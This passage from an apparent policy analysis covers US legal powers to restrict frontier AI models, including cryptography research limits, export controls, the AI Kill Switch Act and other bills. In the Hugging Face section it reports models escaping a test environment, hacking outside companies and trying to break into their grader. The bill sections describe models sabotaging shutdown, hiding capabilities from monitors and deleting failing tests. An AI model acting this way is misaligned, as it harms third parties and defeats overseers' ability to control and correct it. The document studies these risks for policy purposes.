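It is less likely that the companies stopped. In their statement, they announced no pause, described testing their models' cryptographic abilities as current practice, and cited the argument that slowing research will not stop adversaries. Companies that had agreed to halt the work would be unlikely to have written that. They may have limited the work to fewer people, which is part of what the NSA reportedly wanted.

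### What law could enforce such limits

Officials have reportedly considered more lasting rules that would require security clearances, let the government see findings first and limit who can use the models. Neither the agencies nor the companies mentioned such rules in their December statements. If a company refused to follow them, the government would need a legal power to compel it, and each obvious candidate covers only part of the problem.

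BIS already controls exports of products designed to defeat encryption and the technology needed to develop them. A detailed method for breaking a cipher could fit that category, so the Commerce Department could restrict it without the novel theory behind its order on Fable 5. It could also use the deemed-export rule to keep the method from many of a company's foreign researchers, which would come close to a clearance requirement. But export law does not stop Americans from doing the research in the United States.

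The rules exempt published information and research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. Researchers lose the research exemption if they accept restrictions on national-security grounds. A company that voluntarily agreed to the NSA's limits could therefore make its own work easier to control.

**Patent secrecy.** Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year and is renewable, and a person who violates it can go to prison for up to two years. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received such an order for an encryption device. Officials withdrew it within months, after he and his university protested. The Act is of little use against an AI company, because abstract mathematics does not qualify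 for a patent and the company can choose not to apply for one.

**Classification.** Under President Obama's 2009 executive order, officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. A discovery by Anthropic's staff on Anthropic's computers does not normally meet that test. Congress made an exception for nuclear weapons, so even a private citizen's work on them can be secret from the start. In 1979 a federal judge relied on that exception to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Congress has made no equivalent exception for codebreaking.

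Security clearances would get around this gap because researchers would agree to the restrictions. People who accept a clearance promise to protect classified information, and those with access to the most sensitive material must usually submit related writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such a promise against a former CIA officer, although the government did not claim that his book contained classified information. If the NSA told cleared researchers which systems worried it most, they would find it hard to publish anything about those systems without permission. This would probably give the government more control over what researchers publish than any of the three laws, but only over those who signed.

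The government could perhaps demand the company's findings under the Defense Production Act's power to collect information, but that power would not let it forbid the company from sharing them with anyone else.

The First Amendment limits all these routes, most severely where the government tries to prevent publication. Courts call this a *prior restraint* and presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Officials would have a better case against someone about to publish a working attack on the banks' encryption, since the harm would be direct and fast. A patent secrecy order also restrains speech, although the inventor has at least applied for a patent. A limit on sharing unpublished methods with foreigners, or a promise given in return for a clearance, is easier to defend. Courts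 have not settled whether the Constitution protects research itself as speech, but a judge might never reach that question, because no statute clearly authorises the government to stop the research.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The government has tried to control cryptography through export law before. Until the end of 1996, the State Department treated strong encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. The only versions American companies could easily export were weakened ones, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found one in three and a half hours using a network of university workstations.

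The controls also produced odd results. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer named Philip Karn export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but not a floppy disk containing the same code.

Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled the next year that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton then moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list, and Patel ruled against the new rules as well. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed with her by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that applicants could not get a refusal properly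 reviewed in court. Today's export-control statute, ECRA, is open to some of the same objections.

Although *Bernstein* is well known, it is a weak precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they had reheard it, the government relaxed the controls in January 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without a ruling on the relaxed rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

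By 2000 foreign companies were selling strong encryption, so the export controls mostly cost American firms sales. They also did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade encryption.

The comparison with 2026 is only partly fair. In the 1990s officials restricted tools that protect people, whereas the NSA now wants to contain knowledge of how to break those tools. Publishing a practical attack on current encryption might endanger people's bank accounts, which publishing Bernstein's program would not have done.

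### Whether a pause would help

Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei. A pause would leave less to steal and give defenders more time to change their systems. Some will need a lot of time. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that some security components may be difficult or impossible to update once installed. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. Hospitals and water companies will probably take longer.

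This is a strong argument for keeping a known attack secret for a while, but a weaker argument for not looking for other attacks. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, draws that distinction in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same mathematics. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

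Some evidence supports her view. Two American companies separately found weaknesses within a few months. In November, the Chinese developer MiniMax published attacks, with code, that its own AI model had helped find, according to TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026). A Chinese company that the NSA cannot ask to stop is therefore searching in the same field, although its attacks were on experimental schemes and do not show that it has found what the American companies found.

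A pause would also deprive defenders of knowledge. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at codebreaking, because the world is choosing its next generation of encryption. Anthropic's researchers, for example, found HAWK's weakness before anyone depended on it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reproduces a similar appeal from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of more than 20 cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers. The group urged AI companies to share what they had tried and which systems had resisted attack. If the companies stop testing the post-quantum standards, everyone will move to them with less evidence that they are safe.

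Secrecy about the findings has drawbacks. Bitcoin, which relies on the older kind of cryptography, fell by as much as 22% on 4 December amid rumours, including a false claim that OpenAI had proved a result about the power of ordinary computers. Secrecy may also delay foreign codebreakers less than officials hope, because they can get clues from which methods American companies hurry to replace. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from one common older method.

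Many cryptographers also have a reason to distrust the NSA. Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker cannot predict. In 2006 NIST adopted a standard random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that the NSA had promoted, and documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the agency had deliberately built in a weakness. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. In Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), a partisan account, the security researcher Matt Suiche recalls that the NSA promoted Dual_EC the last time it told the world which cryptography to trust. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, expects AI to uncover other hidden weaknesses. In 2015 the House voted 383–43 for his amendment to stop NIST from consulting the NSA to alter encryption standards, but the final bill left it out.

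The NSA's conduct in December does not fit the suspicion that it wanted to keep reading everyone's messages. It urged a faster move to stronger encryption, and VandeHei reports that it issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected. AI research has also helped to clear the agency of suspicion. In October Anthropic researchers traced the unexplained numbers behind a set of standard encryption curves, which the NSA had supplied in the 1990s, to an ordinary random-number generator. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had run a bounty for the answer, wrote that this ruled out the best-known way of hiding a weakness in the curves, although one of the rules used to select them remains unexplained.

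## Bills that would give the government a statutory power to stop a model

No federal statute lets an official order an American company to switch off an AI model because it is dangerous. In June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved the same result with an export order that rested on weak legal ground, and the NSA's request about cryptography had no known statutory basis. Members of both parties have since proposed laws that would explicitly give the government this power, and Anthropic has drafted its own proposals.

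No such bill had passed by early December 2026. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats take control of both houses that month and want stricter AI rules than the Republicans they replace. But AP reported that lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to put into a final bill, or on whether federal law should override state AI laws. President Trump, who has resisted anything that might slow the industry, could veto any bill they pass.

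### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's strongest models escaped a restricted test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw and used exposed logins. They operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

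METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated. It found that the models had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

Other developers had similar problems. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, and Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. In Anthropic's case, an outside vendor had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet.

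The Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did little financial damage, but it exposed a gap in federal powers. Companies had agreed to show officials their models before release. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) pointed out that this voluntary commitment would not stop a model still in testing.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The incident gave them an occasion to introduce the bill, but they were already working on it, since the draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July. They also had Fable 5 in mind. Rep. Ted Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut that model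 down.

The bill applies to a company that offers an AI system to others through a hosted service or similar channel and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, $100 million buys about 7×10^25 FLOP, a little below the threshold in Biden's reporting order, and it will buy more as computing gets cheaper. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would update both definitions every year.

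Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut a model down. Homeland Security could not order a company to act until a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include unintended model conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. They also include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding its capabilities from a monitoring system.

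The broadest category is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a model that changes its own safety restrictions without permission and one that gains unauthorised access to its own weights. The category has no minimum level of harm, so read literally, it covers a coding assistant that deletes a failing test when its user wanted the bug fixed. An order must be "proportionate" to the incident, which should rule out a shutdown in such a case, but officials would have wide discretion in more serious cases.

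**Orders and appeals.** The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order through CISA's director, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about the order and the reasons for it. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

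A company could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, in both cases after a hearing. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI system, so the higher penalty would be ruinous for it, though the largest developers could afford it for a while.

The bill would do less about the two episodes behind it than its sponsors suggest. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI models were in a test when they escaped. Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown would argue that the term covers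 the escape.

Fable 5 is a harder case for the sponsors because Homeland Security probably could not have issued an order under the bill. Nobody reported that the model had pursued a goal of its own or caused mass harm, and the Amazon researchers who found the weakness were arguably also doing structured testing. The bill does not repeal or limit the export law, so Commerce could still have used it, as it could in any case where Homeland Security had no grounds to act.

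If a model escaped control, the bill would be a clear improvement. Officials would not have to pretend that the danger was foreigners' access to the model, and the company could go to court, which the export-control statute mostly prevents. But the government would still have no power to act on a warning, because it could issue an order only after an incident.

By 5 October the bill had several more co-sponsors, mostly Democrats but also the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna, and PolicyRisk listed no roll-call votes on it.

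### Whether a switch is itself a weakness

The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a compulsory off switch is a deliberate vulnerability. The Clipper Chip, an encryption device the NSA developed in 1993, had built-in government access, and researchers found a serious flaw in it within a year. If banks and power grids come to depend on AI agents, an attacker who gained control of the switch could take them all down at once. Foreign governments might also avoid American models that Washington can have switched off.

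The sponsors have not answered this directly. The closest reply came from a supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who said in their press release that "brakes are the reason cars go fast." He argued that customers will trust AI with more important work if its developer can stop it. That supports having a switch but doesn't show that it would be secure. The bill's text is more helpful because it directs officials to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require developers to be able to slow a model down or move customers to an earlier version.

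The objection seems overstated for models that run on the developer's own servers. The developer can already turn these off, as Anthropic did in June within five hours of receiving Commerce's letter. Under the bill, the company would still operate the controls, whereas the Clipper Chip gave the government a way to decrypt users' communications.

The objection is much stronger for copies that run on a customer's network. A developer often has no access to these copies, and the bill could force it to create that access. Judge Lin dismissed the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, partly because the company had no way to do so. The bill has no exception for models on military networks, so unless CISA wrote one, Anthropic might have to install the shutdown mechanism that the Pentagon was worried about.

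### Reporting without a power to stop

A month earlier, Moran had introduced a milder bill that would not give anyone the power to order a shutdown. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous events and abilities within seven days of learning of them. Commerce would decide which models the bill covers, and a company that failed to report could pay up to $2 million a day.

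Developers would have to report, among other things, attempts by a model to evade human oversight, theft of weights, and abilities that could seriously help someone carry out cyber-attacks or make biological weapons. They would also have to report a model that, without prompting, showed it could greatly speed up AI research, and near misses where only luck prevented the harm. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or continuing serious risk.

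The bill treats testing more carefully than the Kill Switch Act does. It excludes behaviour that a company provoked *solely* through a test designed to provoke it, but only if the model was not in public use and the behaviour did not indicate how the model would act in public use. Under the bill, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

Regular reports would correct one fault in the June order, which was that officials acted on a jailbreak they had heard about the day before. If the bill had been in force, Anthropic would have had to describe its Mythos models' hacking abilities in writing, and Commerce could have asked its questions earlier. But the reports might also make such orders more common. The bill forbids agencies to use a report to regulate the company that filed it, except to prevent a national-security risk. Commerce could presumably cite a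 company's own report in an export-control letter, which would give developers a reason to write as little as they can.

The AI Incident Reporting Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June with Moran as its only sponsor (LegiScan, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a broader bipartisan bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would combine incident reports with audits and risk-management plans in a single national standard. It would address the secrecy of the White House's review scheme better than either of Moran's bills, but its national standard would reopen the dispute over state laws.

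### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill on 3 September that would go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the United States would also seek international agreements to stop others from building it.

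Unlike the Kill Switch Act, this bill would apply before anything went wrong and would cover training as well as use. It would also replace private requests and letters to individual companies with a rule that binds every developer.

The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, says the term includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's frontier models arguably meet that test. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". A court might read the bill as a ban on products that people already use, whether or not Congress intended that. A second test covers systems able to plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government.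 That is closer to the danger the sponsors describe, but there is no agreed way to measure this ability.

The bill also depends on a regulator that does not exist. If Congress were slow to fund it or the president were slow to appoint its leaders, the temporary pause could last for years. Casar was still promoting the bill as the alternative to Amodei's plan on 30 November, when he wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The bill had not become law by December.

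### The chip bills in the defence act

The proposals closest to passing would not let anyone stop an American model. On 30 November, lawmakers were negotiating whether to add three chip bills to the annual defence act, which Congress must pass before the end of the year, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic and OpenAI support all three:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.
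- The Chip Security Act would require closer tracking of AI chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would tighten limits on the chip-making equipment that China can buy.

The administration can trade away chip controls, as it did with those on the H20 and the H200. The Blackwell ban would prevent this for Blackwell chips for 18 months, correcting a fault in the controls. It would not affect sales of the H200, which belongs to an older generation.

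Tracking would help investigators in smuggling cases like Megaspeed's, but it would not show who was renting a chip over the internet. The separate Remote Access Security Act covers such rentals.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei has asked for a law that could be used against his own company. On 10 June, two days before Commerce took Fable 5 offline, he wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous AI deployments, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. The framework Anthropic published with that essay would also require developers to issue a risk report at least every six months and hire independent evaluators. It proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from seeking out lenient ones, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

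After the Hugging Face incident, Amodei began to argue for slowing development itself. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a more capable group of misaligned agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, then talks with authoritarian governments, including China's.

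On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law:

- **Risk assessments.** Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with "employee-like access" would check a company's safety practices from within.
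- **A speed limit.** A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing.** The government could block training or release when a model passed set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei's speed limit, the most original of these, would give humans two or three months to study each model before it helped build another. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, and Amodei thinks models may soon be able to build a successor without people. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself that exempts safety work. It has also postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January.

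No existing federal power was designed to cover training or a company's internal use of a model, where the July incident began. Amodei's plan covers both and would replace requests like the NSA's with published duties. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

The waiting period is hard to enforce because nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its chips are helping to train a successor or answering customers' questions. Enforcement therefore depends on the evaluators inside. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the plan but reports that companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that gaming a risk report would be hard for a determined company.

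The plan also needs a definition of "dangerous", and Anthropic's is narrow. Under a confidential Anthropic draft bill that Politico obtained in October, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the draft would let officials act on a threat of harm, but they would have struggled to show that the Fable 5 jailbreak posed a threat that large.

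### OpenAI's essay

A few hours after Amodei's November essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly well-behaved AI if it became too much smarter than them. They said developers should therefore agree on limits to AI's abilities and raise them only as safety methods and human abilities improve.

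They proposed to measure ability partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

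The essay gives governments no particular role and does not say who would check that companies keep to the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. It therefore does not fix any of the legal defects in the existing powers. A shared standard might still make officials' requests less arbitrary, because officials could cite a limit the company had already accepted.

### The charge of regulatory capture

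*Regulatory capture* means that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them against competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had backed a California law exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

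Trump made a similar point in September 2026 when he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The sceptics' answer comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation because it benefits them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, applied this argument to Amodei's November plan. He said that regulation for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let established developers write the rules and shut others out. He also objected that Amodei had written nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop a model, a fair complaint after the events of June.

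The details of Amodei's plan mostly count against Sacks's version of the charge. The plan would keep the company's legal liability and let states add stricter rules, which a company seeking protection would not normally request. The waiting period applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would most affect the leading company, and a rival could use the time to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race.

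More worryingly, the leading companies might benefit together. Amodei's September plan, which the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed within two days, included an antitrust waiver so that companies could agree on how fast to develop AI. In most industries, competitors who agreed to slow down would be running a cartel. Karpf, who shares some of Amodei's fears about a race, concludes that the companies should not be trusted to police themselves.

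Congress can adopt the idea of a power to stop models without adopting the terms Anthropic proposed. Lieu and Moran, for example, set their damage threshold at $100 million, a tenth of the figure in Anthropic's draft.

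## How fast each power works and who can check it

The times in this table run from the first specific step that officials or companies have disclosed, so some are rough.

| Action | Time from concern to effect | Time to reversal | Public text | Court ruling | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting order under the Defense Production Act (October 2023) | Months | 15 months | Yes | No | The next president revoked it |
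| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Months | 4 months to non-enforcement, 22 to repeal | Yes | No | A press release, then a new rule |
| Letter on Nvidia's H20 (April 2025) | Unclear, but binding on arrival | 3 months | No | No | Officials agreed to grant licences |
| Rule easing H200 sales (January 2026) | About 5 weeks from Trump's announcement | In force | Yes | No | – |
| Supply-chain designation of Anthropic (February 2026) | 3 days from the Pentagon's ultimatum | 4 weeks under one statute; in force under the other | In part | Yes, in two courts | An injunction, for one statute |
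| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About a day | 18 days | No | No | Negotiation |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 (June 2026) | 2 days | 13 days | No | No | Officials' approval |
| Framework for pre-release review (August 2026) | 2 months from the president's order | In force | Order only | No | – |
| Rule on rented computing (November 2026) | 18 months from the promise of a new chip rule | In force | Yes | No | – |
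| NSA's request on cryptography (reported December 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | No | No | Unknown |
| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced July 2026) | Not yet law | – | Yes | – | Lapses on 3 January 2027 unless it passes |

Officials could act within days when they dealt with a single company, but took between five weeks and a year and a half to write a rule for everyone. Only one of these actions led to a court ruling.

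Restrictions on AI arrive fast, as an article in the National Law Review argued in July 2026. The article also argued that reversals come slowly or through litigation, but Nvidia and Anthropic got their products back on sale by negotiating, and Anthropic did so in less than three weeks. A court has ended only one of these measures, and only in part.

### What each instrument requires

One senior official can issue an is-informed letter by signing it, and can withdraw it just as easily. No other agency has to agree to it, and nobody outside the government sees a draft.

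An interim final rule can take effect without prior public comment, but if it is a major rule, BIS must still send it to the White House budget office, which asks other departments for their views. BIS sent its replacement for the Diffusion Rule there in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to the National Law Review. Commerce then said in its regulatory plan that it would issue the rule by 30 September, but it did not appear until 16 November. Disagreement between agencies probably explains much of the delay, because the finished rule took only three days to come into force.

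An ordinary rule also needs a public comment period, usually 30 to 60 days, and the agency has to consider the comments. Commerce's 2024 proposal on reporting large training runs was still not final four months later, when President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

A statute needs a majority in both houses and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Congress can pass one quickly when the two parties broadly agree, as they did in 2024, when it took 50 days to pass the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American users. The parties don't yet agree about AI models.

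Frontier developers now release models faster than the government can complete most of these procedures. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 63 days later. Within another six weeks, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which beat both GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard. The government can issue a letter covering a model before its successor comes out, but if a rule took nine months from first draft to publication, as the chip rule did, a developer moving at Anthropic's pace would release about four more models in that time.

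This matters most for rules that describe particular abilities or amounts of computing power. It matters less for rules such as a duty to report a dangerous incident within seven days, which would work as well for next year's models as for this year's.

### What a court can review

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most federal agencies to take public comments on their rules, and it lets a court cancel a decision that is "arbitrary". A decision can fail that test if the agency ignored important evidence, gave no adequate reason or treated similar cases differently without explaining why.

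ECRA exempts BIS from nearly all of this. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) excludes "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from the rule-making and court-review parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress gave Commerce the same exemption in the 1979 export law, which the National Academies described as the only major export-control statute to contain one.

One of the exceptions covers penalties. BIS must offer a hearing before it fines a company for breaking a licence requirement, but not before it imposes the requirement.

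A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under ECRA. The second argument is hard to win. In 2022 FedEx told the D.C. Circuit that Commerce had no power to penalise it for unknowingly helping customers break export rules. The court ruled against FedEx, holding that a challenger must show the agency crossed a line Congress had plainly drawn, and that an ordinary legal mistake is not enough.

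Under that test, Anthropic would have had more trouble challenging the June order than the order's weak reasoning suggests. Anthropic's most persuasive facts were that weaker models could find the same software flaws and that Commerce had not restricted those models. These facts support a claim that the order was arbitrary, but ECRA bars that claim. Anthropic could have used them only indirectly, perhaps as evidence that the government was punishing it for its speech. It could also have argued that access to a model is not an export. It would have had to show that Commerce was *clearly* wrong, but BIS's own opinions on cloud software would have helped a good deal.

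In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. That ruling may not help exporters, because the Court based it on the Administrative Procedure Act.

### Deference on security

Judges are cautious about national security even when the ordinary rules apply. They reason that officials have secret information and relevant expertise, and that a court's mistake could lead to deaths. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that courts had traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and security matters unless Congress told them to. It took the same approach in January 2025 when it upheld the TikTok law, giving weight to the government's prediction of what China might do with Americans' data even though users' free-speech interests were at stake.

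Judges tend to show less of that caution when they can see the evidence. In 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, partly because its founder had received a state award. A federal judge found the evidence too weak and blocked the listing within two months. Judge Lin likewise rejected the technical claims in the Pentagon's memo on Anthropic, though the D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon much more.

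Xiaomi and Anthropic could make the government produce a record and defend it. A company that challenges an export-control letter might not be able to, because a judge deciding only whether BIS had the power to send the letter has less need to look at the evidence behind it.

Courts can also be quick. Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, about as long as Commerce's controls on Fable 5 lasted. Her final ruling took more than five months. A company's new model may be out of date in nine weeks, so the temporary ruling matters more to the company than the final one.

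### Requests and the law

An informal request is even harder to challenge. Courts review government decisions, but the company decides whether to comply with a request. There may be no written order or stated reason for a judge to examine.

The Constitution offers one way around this. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent booksellers "advisory" notices about books it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated the notices as censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it confirmed that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech. If the NSA had threatened a developer over publishing cryptographic research, the developer could have relied on these cases, but it would have had to prove the threat and be willing to accuse an agency it needs to work with. OpenAI publicly described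 its restricted launch of GPT-5.6 as the best path to a wide release, which would make it difficult for the company to claim later that officials had forced the restrictions.

### What Congress can do without passing a law

The Congressional Review Act gives Congress a simplified procedure for cancelling agency rules, under which a minority of senators cannot block the vote. The Act covers BIS's published rules but not a rule aimed at a particular company, so this check does not apply to an is-informed letter either.

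The remaining check is for members of Congress to ask questions. ECRA entitles the chair or the senior minority member of the relevant committee to demand export-control information, even if it is confidential. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, used this power on 23 July 2026 to demand information about AI chips. Six days later she sent Commerce a longer letter about lost staff and slow licences, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). A member of the minority can do little if Commerce doesn't answer. The Democrats will chair the committees from January and can then issue subpoenas.

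### The licence queue

An export-control letter takes effect in a day, but the company that receives one may then have to apply for a licence and wait. The Bureau of Industry and Security handled about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Anthropic took almost exactly that long to go from Mythos to Mythos 5, so a developer that needed an ordinary licence for each model could receive it just as the next model came out.

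The average rose from 38 days in 2023 to 60 in 2024, so most of the increase to 62 days came under President Biden. Warren compared the 62 days with the 2023 average and blamed the present leadership for the delays.

The official average also counts only the applications that BIS finished. Companies describe much longer waits:

- CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 exporters in early 2026, most of them in the semiconductor industry. Of those who answered the question, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days.
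- Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reported on a July survey of 31 companies by the US-China Business Council. Almost a third had licences that had been pending for one to two years.

Both surveys are small and went to companies that want faster licences, so they can't be used to measure the backlog. They do suggest how the average could be 62 days while some applicants waited more than a year. Several exporters told CSIS that applications for China seemed to stall at the last stage while BIS's leaders decided on a policy. The regulations require BIS to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days.

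BIS has also lost staff. GAO found that its funded positions grew from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, without a long-term workforce plan. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg story carried by Transport Topics, reports that its headcount has since fallen by 101, or 19%, and that at least 15 licensing officers have left. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, insisted on being able to veto nearly every licence, whereas his predecessors had rarely dealt with individual cases. When companies complained about delays, he reportedly told them to call him.

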